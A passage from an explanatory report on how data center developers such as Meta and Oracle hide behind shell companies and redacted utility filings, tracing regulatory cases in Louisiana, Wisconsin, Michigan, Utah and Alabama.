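Sometimes a regulator names the owner. Beasley (2026) reported in *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant* that the Ohio Power Siting Board approved a 250 MW gas plant in Licking County in June and identified the customer, Sidecat LLC, as an affiliate of Meta. The plant will have no physical connection to the grid. Its permit made public the company, location and size, none of which would necessarily have appeared in a utility's queue.

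### A search that began with survey markers

Reporters started with a company name and looked for its owner, but Mason McCallister, a realtor who lives in Bells, a rural community an hour north of Dallas, had no name to start from. He saw survey markers near his home in 2025 and suspected a data center, according to *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026). He found no announcement and nothing on the county's agendas, and several local officials told him they knew of no project.

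McCallister searched property records and asked neighbors whether they had sold. His wife, also a realtor, asked the surveyors who was buying. He gradually identified the companies that had contracts with landowners around him, including Roundtop Assets LLC and Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure group in Fort Worth. He then found a power plant permit from a company with the same address as Black Mountain. The permit suggested that the companies were interested in the area for a data center, which could use such a plant as its own source of power.

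A shared address is better evidence when it is a company's own office than when it belongs to a law firm or a registered agent, which proves little. Here the permit and the land contracts also concerned the same area. In March 2026 McCallister drove 100 miles to a town hall about a different project and asked Black Mountain's chief executive, Rhett Bennett, who confirmed that the company was exploring a data center near Bells. Bennett said it would start two years after the Fort Worth project.

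A county commissioner said nobody had presented anything to the county government. A records request there would probably have found nothing. McCallister's method worked because options on land and applications for environmental permits leave public traces before a developer needs anything from the county. However, it took months and identified only the developer, Black Mountain, which might not have had an end user yet.

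### What company registers contain

A state register usually lists a company's name, the date it was formed, an agent who accepts legal papers and the signature of whoever filed the form. Some states also require a manager's name and a business address. The people listed may not be the owners. Nevada does not require owners' names, as Quartz notes, so J5's owner could be identified from the state's records only because the filing listed a Meta lawyer as manager and gave Meta's address. A more careful company could have listed a hired manager and an agent's office.

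Tracing succeeded when companies had reused a signatory or an address. Nobody can count the companies that avoided this, so the successful cases make the method look better than it is. Meta seems to use shell companies routinely. Goldenstein and Foxhall report that it also negotiated tax abatements in Fort Worth and El Paso through two Delaware companies, Winner LLC and Wurldwide LLC.

The federal register of beneficial owners was supposed to fill this gap, but since a Treasury rule of March 2025, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. The public could never search the register, which Congress reserved mainly for law enforcement and national security agencies. Banks could check their own customers with their consent, and bank regulators also had some access.

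The 2025 rule probably made little difference to companies like J5. The original law already exempted publicly traded companies and the subsidiaries they wholly own, so Meta's shell companies would not have had to report their owners. The rule matters more for small private developers, which would otherwise have had to report theirs.

### Hyperion: when the name does not settle the ownership

Meta's largest data center, Hyperion, is in Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana. Meta formed Laidley LLC, the company that would hold it, in Delaware on March 15, 2024. In late October, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve power plants for the site in case U-37425. The application's title referred only to "a significant customer project in North Louisiana". Meta announced the data center about five weeks later, in early December.

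Although the application did not name the customer, it showed roughly how much power the customer wanted, because Entergy proposed three gas plants with a total capacity of 2,262 MW. A group of large energy users later told regulators that the data center would raise Entergy's electric needs in Louisiana by about 30%, according to S&P Global. Few companies could have been planning a project of that size.

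The commission approved the plants on August 20, 2025. By then everyone in the case knew the customer was Meta, but the ownership was about to change. On October 21 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Blue Owl paid about $3 billion for 80% of the project, and Meta kept 20% in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. The structure now has four parts:

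| Company | Role at Hyperion |
|---|---|
| Laidley LLC | Owns the data center and is Entergy's customer |
| Beignet Investor LLC | Parent of Laidley; borrowed $27 billion for the project |
| Blue Owl Capital | Manages the funds that bought the 80% stake |
| Meta | Keeps 20%, rents the data center and guarantees some of Laidley's payments |

Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, described this structure to the commission. Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer at the environmental law organization Earthjustice, acted for two nonprofits, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Even the motion is inconsistent about who created Beignet. In one passage Blue Owl creates Beignet, which owns 80% of the data center while Meta owns 20%. In another, Blue Owl and Meta create Beignet together. Earthjustice's *Consumer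 Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* describes Meta's 20% as a share of the holding company rather than of the data center. Miller also noted that Beignet had not registered in Louisiana, so there was no second state filing to consult.

On any of these accounts, the beneficial owner and the end user are no longer the same. Tracing Laidley's majority owner would lead to an investment firm, but Meta will run the computers. Meta rents the building through a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033, after which Beignet could sell the site or find a new tenant. Another company could then move in while the site, the megawatts and even Entergy's customer stayed the same, so an outside verifier would need to recheck the end user periodically.

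### What the motion asked for, and what the commission did

Miller filed the motion on January 14, 2026, noting that Beignet had registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day of the commission's vote. Meta and Blue Owl were therefore probably already working on the deal while the commission was still considering the old structure, though the registration date does not show that Entergy knew. Miller asked the commission to investigate whether anyone had misled it, review whether Entergy had acted prudently, and subpoena Meta's financing agreements.

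The nonprofits were mainly worried about money. They argued that if Meta left early, other customers might have to pay for gas plants with a 30-year life. They also doubted that Meta's guarantee would hold now that Meta was no longer Laidley's parent.

The Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026) discussed the motion on February 25. Its staff considered the motion a request to reopen the case, filed after the ten-day deadline, and saw no new evidence that justified reopening it. The commissioners accepted this without a vote by taking no action. Entergy's lawyer, Skylar Rosenbloom, argued that although the guarantee is headed "parent guaranty", its terms do not require Meta to be Laidley's parent. Davante Lewis, the only commissioner who had opposed the project, said he still had questions about Blue Owl but thought the guarantee offered significant protection.

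Miller was right that the guarantee Entergy then held covered only Laidley's payments toward construction. Larry Hand, an Entergy executive, replied that Meta owed another guarantee for the electric service agreement before it took effect, which he expected in December 2026, and that Laidley would get no power without that guarantee. Laidley's 15-year contract with Entergy is also separate from Meta's four-year leases. These safeguards answer much of the concern about costs, but they depend on Entergy enforcing them.

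The hearing also showed that a utility may know little about who owns its customer. Hand said under oath that Meta had set up Laidley to own the data center, which explains the company's origin more clearly than the Delaware register does. But he had not heard of Blue Owl until the deal became public, and he learned the terms "from the news articles, as did most of the world". Entergy must tell the commission's staff about any change that affects its protections, but a financing deal that leaves the guarantee intact might not count as such a change.

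The guarantee may be a better clue for an outsider than the ownership records. A shell company has few assets, so a utility about to spend billions of dollars will want a promise from a company that can pay. An investor can buy most of a project without changing who made that promise. Entergy had filed Meta's signed guarantee in the case, with the limit on Meta's liability redacted.

Knowing Meta's name did not give anyone the right to question the company, however. In April 2025 an administrative law judge had refused to make Meta and Laidley parties to the case, reasoning that the commission could decide it without them. The issue returned when Entergy applied for seven more gas generators, three battery projects and hundreds of miles of transmission lines. The nonprofits sought Meta's records, and on July 10, 2026, Judge Melanie Verzwyvelt ordered the company to hand over data on the project's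 costs and power needs. WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026) reports that she later declined to reconsider the ruling and referred it to the commissioners.

They overturned it on August 12. Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records* (2026) describes the records as support for Meta's projections of investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand. By then, the planned investment had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The public knew the company, the site and the headline figure of 5 gigawatts, but the nonprofits could not check how Meta had arrived at its demand forecast.

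### Rapides Parish: a secret that many people knew

In central Louisiana, the developer Applied Digital relied on nondisclosure agreements with officials. Journalists used records requests to obtain the agreements for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", code names for a data center near Boyce in Rapides Parish. Michigan Public reports that the signers included at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the England Economic and Industrial Development District, the state-created board that negotiated the deal.

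Members of the state's economic development agency had signed NDAs in December 2024, and the board signed in January 2026. Residents began hearing rumors in late 2025. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, said that people who asked about the project got no answer or were told the details were confidential. The board approved the deal with little discussion at a public meeting on April 23, 2026. The state announced it in May as Delta Forge 1, a $3.6 billion campus, about 17 months after the first NDAs were signed.

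So many people signed confidentiality agreements that the secret was widely known inside government, but the agreements also bound people whom residents might have asked for help. Ralph Hennessy, the board's director, said that Applied Digital had required the agreements and that they were legal.

Unlike J5 and DB Stu, Applied Digital made these agreements in its own name, so anyone who could get a copy could have identified the developer without searching company registers. The agreements would not necessarily have shown who the end user was, because Applied Digital builds data centers for other companies to use.

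## Wisconsin: a commission orders a utility to remove redactions

Louisiana's utility regulators voted to keep Meta's records closed. Wisconsin's regulators were eventually more open about the company's data center in Beaver Dam, but only after letting the local utility hide for ten months how much power the site would use.

Beaver Dam's council approved an agreement with Degas LLC in 2024 without any mention of a data center. In April 2025 the utility, Alliant Energy, asked the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin to approve a contract to supply the site. Large customers often pay under a tariff, a published set of rates and terms. Alliant also has a special tariff, from 2000, that lets it negotiate terms with a single customer and then submit the contract to the commission. According to Wisconsin Watch's *PSC approves Alliant Meta data center power deal* (2026), Alliant negotiated the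 Beaver Dam contract privately, asked the commission to approve it unchanged and requested extensive redactions.

The public version of Alliant's proposal did not mention Meta. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Alliant Energy Proposes Special Electric Rates for Meta's Data Center* (2026) reports that Alliant had blacked out the power demand, the length of the contract and the calculation of termination payments, and that some pages were almost entirely black. The public version showed that the customer would make certain payments however little power it used, and would pay to leave early, but not the amounts. Alliant wrote that the agreement "will not harm other customers", but people who had only the public version could not check this.

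Other parties to the case named the customer, Degas, in their own filings. Meta announced in November 2025 that it was behind the project, and the trade magazine ENR reports that Meta broke ground on November 12. The contract's terms stayed redacted for another three months.

### How a utility claims secrecy, and how others can challenge it

The commission's rule on confidential papers puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Procedure and Practice* (2024), the utility files a full copy and a redacted copy, with an affidavit that summarizes the record and gives a legal ground for withholding it. The most relevant grounds here are that the information is a trade secret or would help a competitor of the utility. The commission then has 30 days to decide. If the case includes a hearing, the administrative law judge who runs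 it for the commissioners can rule on requests made there.

The test for confidentiality is lenient, because the commission must grant a request if there is a "reasonable basis" to conclude that the information is exempt from disclosure. The papers are also confidential from filing until 14 days after a refusal. Even a bad claim can therefore keep a number secret for up to 44 days, and for much longer if nobody examines it closely.

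Approval only marks a record as possibly exempt, and anyone can still request the record under the state's public records law. The commission must also let intervenors review confidential papers before it acts on them. In the Alliant case, some intervenors signed confidentiality agreements and read the whole contract, which parties to the Michigan and Utah cases could not do.

Some redactions would probably fail even a lenient test. *Data Center Secrecy Is Unacceptable* (Content, 2025) describes a commission filing whose public version omitted the name "Microsoft" and pages of other information. The filing concerned a site in Racine County where President Joe Biden had announced the company's role in 2024. Tom Content directs the Citizens Utility Board, which represents utility customers, so he is not neutral. He does not identify the filing or the utility's stated reason for the redactions,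 but it is hard to think of a good one, because a company's name cannot be a trade secret at a site where the president has already announced it.

Content also reports that the commission warned utilities and their lawyers at a 2025 training session that it would examine their confidentiality requests more closely. The commission accepted Alliant's application the same year.

### A records request for the megawatts

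On October 1, 2025, the nonprofit law center Midwest Environmental Advocates asked the commission for full copies of two documents whose public versions omitted the amount of power. One concerned Beaver Dam, and the other a campus in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, where the developer is Vantage Data Centers and the utility is We Energies.

*Group sues PSC over Meta data center energy records* (Schulz, 2025) describes what happened next, drawing mostly on the group's later lawsuit. The commission asked for new versions without the redactions. On November 17 it released the Port Washington document, which showed a request to connect a 1,300 MW facility to the transmission system. The group got this figure in under seven weeks. The city of Port Washington's development agreement did not bind the state commission, but it would have made it hard for the city to release such a figure. Content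 writes that the agreement defines confidential information very broadly and obliges the city to help the developer fight any lawsuit for its release.

The commission refused to release the Beaver Dam figure five days after Meta broke ground there. According to Midwest Environmental Advocates' *MEA Files Lawsuit to Challenge Secrecy Surrounding Energy Demands* (2025), the commission's reasons were that the document contained trade secrets and that keeping them secret served the public interest. The group sued on December 9.

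Michael Greif, a legal fellow at the group, argues that a trade secret must have independent economic value, and that the Port Washington release is the best evidence that a data center's power demand has none. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because one company may be willing to publish a number that another wants to keep from its rivals. The timing is a bigger problem for the commission's position. Rivals already knew where Meta was building and when it planned to open, so they would have learned much less from the megawatts alone than they would have in April.

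### The February hearing

The commission held two public hearings on the contract on February 24, 2026. According to the Sierra Club (2026), which opposed the contract, 86% of the speakers raised concerns about the redactions. Don Ferber, a Madison resident, said people lacked the information they needed to comment on whether the deal protected them.

Two days later the administrative law judge, Michael Newmark, raised the problem himself at a hearing for the parties. Wisconsin Public Radio's *PSC Requires Alliant Energy to Disclose Data Center Rates* (2026) gives the fullest account of the arguments. Newmark mainly argued that one redaction forces others. If the utility redacts a number in its application, witnesses must redact it from their testimony, commissioners cannot mention it when they debate the case in an open meeting, and the written decision must leave it out. He wanted a record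 that would be "defensible in court and in the court of public opinion".

Content had already argued in public that the contract was too short while its length was still redacted, so listeners could not tell whether it was five years or fifteen.

Alliant's lawyer, David Zoppo, denied that the company was trying to be secretive. He said the redactions protected the customer's information and would help Alliant get the best terms for its existing customers if it negotiated similar deals in future. The concern about future deals was realistic, since the commission later heard evidence of 12 other potential data centers in Alliant's territory, and a developer that knew what Meta paid would be unlikely to offer more. But this argument applies mainly to prices. It is much less clear how knowing the size of Meta's site would help another developer bargain.

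Alliant's third argument was that secrecy was necessary to "attract and accommodate" Meta and to compete with other states. That may have been true in April 2025, but by February Meta had been building in Beaver Dam for three months.

The commission's staff had let the application go ahead. Sophia Rogers, a lawyer for the commission, said that staff "failed to recognize just how over-redacted the application really was", and that this had become clear only with hindsight and a fuller record. Her explanation is candid but probably incomplete. On at least one figure, Beaver Dam's power demand, the commission seems to have changed its mind rather than noticed an oversight. It had defended keeping that figure secret in November, when it refused the records request. In a February notice on WisPolitics, the contract's opponents complained that the commission had supported the redactions on the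 ground that the demand was a trade secret.

After a closed session, Zoppo promised that Alliant would work with its customer to remove as many redactions as possible. The commission gave the company until 4 p.m. the next day.

### The two versions compared

The new version, filed on February 27, disclosed the customer's name, the maximum demand and the contract length, but Alliant kept other terms redacted. *Alliant Energy ordered to refile data center power plans* (Duran, 2026) describes a letter to the judge in which Alliant executive Rebecca Valcq defended the remaining redactions.

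| Item | April 2025 | February 27, 2026 | Ground for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Withheld | Degas LLC | Protecting the customer's information |
| Maximum demand | Withheld | Up to 220 MW | Alliant's general arguments; the commission had also called the site's demand a trade secret |
| Contract length | Withheld | 10 years | Alliant's general arguments about Meta and later deals |
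| Commercial operation dates | Presumably withheld | Withheld | Trade secret |
| Minimum demand | Presumably withheld | Withheld | Trade secret |
| Prices for demand and service | Withheld | Withheld | Trade secret |
| Termination price | Withheld | Withheld | Trade secret |

Alliant lost nothing by disclosing the name, because other parties had already used it. The name also identified only a shell company. Days after the refiling, the Sierra Club described Meta as "widely assumed" to be the customer, although Meta had announced the data center three months earlier.

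The 220 MW figure was the most useful disclosure. It is six to eight times the whole city's current peak demand, and it sets an upper limit on how much computing the site could run on Alliant's power. The minimum demand remained secret. Meta must pay for that amount even if it no longer needs the power, so the minimum is probably a better guide to how much the company is confident of using.

Of the remaining redactions, the prices are the easiest to justify as trade secrets, for the reason Zoppo gave. The operation dates are harder to justify because Meta had already said that the data center would open in 2027, although exact dates could still reveal how quickly it planned to expand.

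The commission moved the deadline for comments from March 3 to March 9, which gave the public only ten days after the refiling to use the new information. Alliant also had to refile its testimony, exhibits and answers to other parties' questions with fewer redactions, but not until later, and the commission could reject those versions too. Wisconsin Watch reports that more details of the contract became public as the case went on.

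The judge's order worked much faster than the records request. Alliant disclosed the 220 MW one day after the hearing, while the lawsuit over the Beaver Dam document was still open in May, five months after Midwest Environmental Advocates filed it. This is partly because Alliant needed the commission's approval and so had a reason to cooperate, whereas a requester under the records law had nothing the company wanted.

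### How the case ended

The three commissioners approved the contract with changes on May 7, 2026, though all of them criticized the secrecy. The chair, Summer Strand, complained of a "black-box approach" that included nondisclosure agreements, heavily redacted filings and "corporate pseudonyms". They approved the contract because the data center would open in 2027 with or without it. Commissioner Kristy Nieto thought a refusal would let Meta operate for up to a year without guardrails (Redman, 2026, *Public Service Commission criticizes Meta lack of transparency, approves data center contract*). A commission can therefore be left with little choice if the utility files late enough or the customer builds quickly enough.

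Wisconsin Public Radio's *With Sharp Criticism, Regulators Approve Electric Rates For Facebook-Meta Data Center* (2026) lists the main changes. The commissioners extended the termination charges to cover the full ten years, and required Alliant to report more and to study what it costs to serve the site. They also required Meta to pay if Degas runs into financial trouble. Like Meta's guarantee in Louisiana, this condition puts on record the parent company's responsibility for its shell company. The commissioners kept the ten-year term, although two weeks earlier they had required at least 15 years from We Energies' data center customers. The public could not compare the two terms until the ten-year term was unredacted.

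The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin voted orally. In *PSC Ensures Stronger Public Transparency, Customer Protections* (2026), it described the vote as preliminary and said a written final order would follow within weeks. The announcement refers throughout to a "data center customer" and names neither Meta nor Degas.

The most important change for future cases was an order that Alliant file a standard tariff for data centers of 100 MW or more. Once the rates are public, a developer has less to gain from learning what an earlier one paid, so Zoppo's argument about bargaining becomes much weaker. A tariff would not necessarily identify the next customers, though, and knowing that there may be 12 more data centers in Alliant's territory does little to help the public find them.

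### We Energies' tariff

We Energies had proposed a standard tariff from the start, in March 2025, but only for customers of at least 500 MW. A data center the size of Meta's in Beaver Dam would have been too small to qualify. On April 24, 2026, the commission lowered the threshold to 100 MW, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). The commission also ordered extra reporting on how the tariff works in practice and on We Energies' agreements with its very large customers. The reports on those agreements could help an outside verifier, but the announcement does not specify whether they will be public or include names, megawatts and dates.

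A dispute over financial security has revealed more about the Port Washington campus. The written decision of May 21 required data center customers to provide this security, and We Energies, Vantage and the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure asked the commission to relax the terms and waive the requirement for Oracle. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, opposed the request. Its *Response of CW to Request of Joint Petitioners for Reopening or Rehearing* (2026) describes the campus as belonging to Vantage and Cloverleaf, and Oracle as a customer that wants to take power there under the tariff. OpenAI is also involved in the project, so Oracle's name on the power account would not by itself identify the end user.

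The commission took no action on the request, which lapsed on July 10, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State rejects petition to reopen AI data center tariff case* (2026). Clean Wisconsin (2026) stated in a July filing that an Oracle subsidiary has also asked a court to review the decision.

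## Michigan and Utah: contracts kept even from parties to the case

Oracle and OpenAI, both involved in the Port Washington campus, are also behind a data center in Saline Township, Michigan. In late October 2025 the utility DTE Electric asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts to supply it with power. According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Intervenes in DTE Data Center Case, Seeks Formal Public Hearing* (2025), DTE disclosed that the customer was Green Chile Ventures LLC, a subsidiary of Oracle, and that the data center would need 1.4 gigawatts, enough for more than a million average homes. But DTE heavily redacted the contracts, and the commission refused to let the state's attorney general read them in full.

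The filing immediately disclosed the parent company's name, whereas reporters in Ohio spent months looking for the parent company in their case. Davidson (2026), in the Michigan Advance, describes the project as a Stargate data center that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital are building, and an earlier article by Davidson identifies OpenAI as the end user. The company on the contract, its parent, the developer and the end user are four different companies, all publicly named.

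### Michigan: approval without a hearing

DTE asked for ex parte approval, in which the commission decides without a public hearing and no other party can submit testimony or demand documents from the utility. Attorney General Dana Nessel, whose office represents utility customers before the commission, filed a notice of intervention on November 6, 2025. She asked for a contested case, the commission's full procedure with evidence and witnesses, in which her office could have sought the unredacted contracts.

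Nessel could cite a recent decision. Earlier in 2025, the commission refused to give ex parte approval to a tariff that another utility, Consumers Energy, had proposed for data centers and other large loads. It wanted evidence first because new data centers have "unique and significant cost implications." A tariff applies to every later customer, which is some reason to examine it more closely than a single contract. But this contract was for as much power as a large city uses, so a mistake in it could also be very expensive.

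On December 18, about seven weeks after DTE's filing, the commission approved both contracts ex parte, with conditions. DTE had to update its tariff for large customers and compare the resources it would need to meet the state's 2040 clean energy requirement with and without the data center. The most disputed condition required DTE to state that Green Chile's payments would cover the cost of serving it, so that other customers would not pay. DTE had 30 days to accept.

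DTE's letter of January 15, 2026, changed the wording of that condition to say that the customer's "aggregate revenues" would cover the costs. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026) explains why Nessel objected. If only the total over the 19-year contract has to cover the costs, other customers could subsidize the data center in the early years and be repaid much later, or not at all if the data center closed early. The commission replied that the new wording did not change how it had allocated costs. An outsider would need the year-by-year payments, the exit fees and the collateral to judge who is right, and Nessel says she could not verify the last two.

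Nessel asked the commission to reopen the case and, separately, to rehear it. A coalition of environmental and consumer groups also petitioned for a rehearing. On March 27, 2026, the three commissioners unanimously denied both of Nessel's requests. They also refused to hold a contested case on six heavily redacted contracts for three battery storage facilities that DTE planned in support of the data center.

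The commission's spokesperson, Matt Helms, told the Michigan Advance that staff had thoroughly reviewed the unredacted contracts. He said that Michigan law obliges DTE to serve the customer and that existing rates lacked the protections in the special contracts. That is a good reason to have special contracts, but it does not explain why the attorney general could not read them under an NDA, as intervenors did in Wisconsin. DTE's wish for approval by certain deadlines might explain it, but Nessel's lawyers later pointed out that those deadlines were redacted, so they could not confirm the urgency.

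Nessel announced an appeal in April and filed her brief on August 6. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center* (2026) sets out her grounds. She mainly argues that state law permits ex parte approval only as a narrow exemption, and that DTE's own filings project a higher cost of service for at least one category of customer. She also argues that the commission did not identify the evidence for its findings and ignored the cost of transmission investments. She wants the Michigan Court of Appeals to cancel the approval and order a contested case.

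Earthjustice, the Sierra Club and two other groups filed a separate brief, and the court has combined the appeals. An Earthjustice lawyer said the deal exposes customers to nearly half a billion dollars in up-front costs. Helms said it would save DTE's other customers $300 million a year. Both figures could be right, because customers might pay a lot at first and save later, a possibility Nessel raised about "aggregate revenues".

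The August briefs appear to be the latest step in the appeal, and nobody seems to have reported a ruling since. Construction was already under way in June. If Nessel wins, her office and other parties could gain access to the contracts, but the ruling might come too late to affect whether the companies build the data center.

In autumn 2026 Nessel also asked the commission to rehear its approval of DTE's special contracts for a Google data center in Van Buren Township. *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (The Alpena News, 2026) again names the company and the township. In both Michigan cases, an outsider looking for large computing sites could learn who was building and where. The redactions matter much more for the attorney general's complaint in the Saline case, which is about money.

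### Utah: a customer with no name

In Utah, the public record does not even name the customer. A March 2025 state law created special rules for customers that need at least 100 MW. According to Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load*, the utility has 90 days to work out whether it can serve such a customer without significant investment. If the utility cannot, the customer may find its own electricity supply.

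In early February 2026 the governor, legislative leaders and the utility Rocky Mountain Power announced the first major agreement under the law. Utah Business' *Rocky Mountain Power advances Utah Operation Gigawatt landmark energy agreement* (2026) quotes the politicians at length but identifies the other party to the agreement only as a "data center customer". On February 10 Rocky Mountain Power (2026) asked the Public Service Commission of Utah, in docket 26-035-05, to approve a contract with "a large-load customer".

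The utility's main witness was Craig Eller, a senior vice president. The public version of Eller (2026), *Direct Testimony of Craig M. Eller*, omits the customer's name, the load, the town, the substation, the length of the contract, the date when service starts, the prices and every estimate of what other customers would gain. Notices entirely replace the contract, the system impact study and the construction agreement. The application gives the load only as more than 100 MW, which is the threshold for the law to apply, so the true figure could be 110 MW or 1,000 MW.

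The public papers still contain some clues:

- A developer is hosting the customer's equipment and has paid for the connection, so the customer is probably a tenant.
- The customer will owe municipal taxes, which suggests a site inside a city or town.
- The site needs no upgrades to the wider transmission network, and the customer will share some facilities that other customers funded.
- Rocky Mountain Power plans to buy extra power on the market in the summers of 2026 and 2027, so it probably expects substantial demand by mid-2026.

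Someone with a list of Utah data centers could use these clues to shorten it, but the clues alone are not enough to identify the site. Nobody appears to have named the customer publicly since the filing. Even the state's witness, Pernichele (2026), calls it just "a Large Load Customer" in the public version of his testimony.

Rocky Mountain Power's contract is with the company whose equipment will be in the building. In Hermantown, the utility's customer was a Google subsidiary that could lease space to others, and in Louisiana it was a company mostly owned by an investment fund. The name in Utah's confidential file might therefore be closer to the end user than the public names in some other states, although a cloud company could still rent the computers to someone else.

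### How "regulator access only" works

Utah's commission already had two levels of protection, "confidential" and "highly confidential". Its rules for the new law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a third, "regulator access only". The Public Service Commission of Utah's *Order Approving Settlement and Denying Motion for Access to Materials* (2026) explains that only agents of the commission and of two state agencies, the Division of Public Utilities and the Office of Consumer Services, may see material with this label. An intervenor may not see it even after signing an NDA.

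Rocky Mountain Power therefore filed its testimony in three versions. The public version omits everything sensitive, the version for intervenors who sign an NDA omits only the passages reserved for regulators, and the three agencies receive the complete version. Others then had to do the same. The docket sheet, Public Service Commission of Utah's *Docket No* (2026), also lists three versions of the consumer office's testimony.

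The rule lets a party object to the label and propose other protections, such as limiting access to people who sign an NDA. If the proposal is reasonable, the utility must prove that someone could use the information to its competitive disadvantage. But the rule presumes that credit terms, pricing terms and the other commercial terms that put them into effect deserve the label, and a challenger who wants any of these has to overcome that presumption. Most disputes about a power contract concern its price, so the presumption will probably decide many of them.

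The Utah Association of Energy Users, a trade group for industrial customers, was the first to seek access in this docket. It needed the charges and the spreadsheets behind them to check the utility's claim that other customers would not subsidize the new load. It did not oppose the contract. In its motion of March 10, 2026, the group offered to show the material only to one lawyer and one expert witness, both of whom had already signed NDAs (Utah Association of Energy Users, 2026).

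The motion also hints at who knows the customer's name. In it, the association listed by line number the passages of Eller's testimony that it wanted to read. The list covers the contract's length but omits the lines with the customer's name, load and town. It also omits the line with the total benefit to other customers, which the association would surely have wanted. The most likely explanation is that the association could already read the omitted lines in the version for intervenors. If so, some private parties know who the customer is, but their NDAs prevent them from telling anyone.

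The association may also have asked for the wrong exhibit. It requested the one that contains the system impact study but cited it as an explanation of the charges, which we would expect to be in the contract. The association could not open either exhibit, so it could easily have confused them.

Rocky Mountain Power (2026) replied that an NDA can stop people from disclosing a price but not from remembering it. The association's members might include future large customers, and its lawyer and witness might advise them in later negotiations. The utility also said the price was irrelevant to the association's question. It said other customers were protected by the credits they received and the costs it left out of their rates, both of which the public testimony described. It added that the state agencies could check the figures.

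The point about memory would count against nearly every NDA in a utility case, but it is more persuasive in Utah than in most states because Utah law lets some large customers buy power elsewhere, so Rocky Mountain Power competes for them. In 2025, when the association was trying to keep Rocky Mountain Power from seeing its rivals' contracts, it had also told the commission that parties should not share the commercial terms of such contracts with anyone who could use them against the companies involved.

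The argument that the price is irrelevant is weaker. Rocky Mountain Power promised that other customers would be better off, and the association wanted to test Eller's estimate of their gain, which depends partly on what the new customer pays.

The commission denied the motion. It found that the information fell under the presumption and that the association had not shown a "clear and convincing need" to see it. It also objected to the timing. The law gave the commission 60 days to decide on the contract, and the association had filed its motion only a week before the hearing, without asking for a faster ruling or a closed session.

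The association contacted the utility on February 24, two weeks after the application, and the two sides talked on February 25 and March 5. The commission did not admit the association as a party until March 3. The hearing came 35 days after the application, so a party that tries to negotiate first, as the commission recommends, can easily run out of time. The commission said that its decision set no precedent and that an earlier motion might allow a closed hearing on particular passages, so a future challenger could do better.

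### The Utah filing came after the connection

| Date | Step | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 7, 2025 | The customer requests more than 100 MW | Nothing |
| By December 31, 2025 | The connection is finished and paid for | Nothing from the utility's filings |
| January 20, 2026 | The utility and the customer sign the contract | Nothing |
| Early February 2026 | State leaders announce the agreement | That a data center is involved |
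| February 10, 2026 | The utility files its application | That the load exceeds 100 MW, with the clues above |
| March 19, 2026 | The commission announces its approval | Nothing more about the customer |

At least nine months passed between the request for power and the first public sign of it in the docket or the announcement. By then, the lines and equipment to supply the site already existed. Anyone relying on commission filings to find new data centers would have missed this one's entire planning stage. A neighbor who watched the construction could have known more, though not necessarily who the customer was.

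The law allows this because the filing deadline runs from the date the contract is signed. Rocky Mountain Power had 15 business days after signing to apply, and it applied on the last day. But the law did not stop the utility from studying the request and building the connection before either side signed. Requiring disclosure when a customer made its request, or when construction started, would have given much more warning.

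Under its terms, the contract needed the commission's approval before Rocky Mountain Power could begin service. An outsider who knew the site could therefore have used the docket to estimate roughly when the computers might start running, but the public version of the filing did not reveal the site.

The commission could still refuse the contract, but had to approve it if the contract followed the law and the customer, rather than existing customers, paid the costs of its own service. The law does not let the commission review other contract terms, and its task did not include considering how the customer would use the electricity.

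### Do regulators see everything?

Utilities answer complaints about redaction by saying that regulators see the full contracts. Alabama Power explains in *How are data center agreements reviewed* that each contract has two versions. The public version omits confidential terms so that competitors, suppliers and other companies cannot exploit them. The Alabama Public Service Commission, its staff and the state attorney general's office receive the complete version, so, according to the company, the redactions "do not limit the regulatory review".

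This is now mostly accurate as a description of who gets the documents, though part of it is recent, as three contracts from 2026 show. Alabama Power filed one in June for Dotier LLC, a Meta subsidiary, one in July for Alabama ADC Holdings LLC, an affiliate of the AI cloud company Nebius, and one in August for Woostor LLC. The Energy and Policy Institute found that the cover letters state that commission staff had reviewed all three contracts in full, but only the August letter mentions the attorney general's office. In July 2026, the commission had asked for that office to receive the contracts and had extended its own period for approval after filing from 10 days to 45.

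| | Michigan: Saline Township | Utah: docket 26-035-05 | Alabama: three contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Named, with its parent company | Withheld | LLCs named; two parents known from other sources |
| Size | 1.4 GW | "More than 100 MW" | Withheld |
| Length | 19 years, according to the attorney general | Withheld | Withheld; "more than a decade", according to the utility |
| Who reviewed the full contract besides commission staff | No consumer advocate | Two state agencies | The attorney general's office, at least for the August contract |

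States differ on who counts as a "regulator." Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, is responsible for defending utility customers but could not read DTE's contracts, while Alabama's attorney general can now read Alabama Power's. Nessel's office does not sell electricity or build data centers, so the need to keep prices from competitors cannot by itself justify excluding it. A nondisclosure agreement would have dealt with any risk of a leak.

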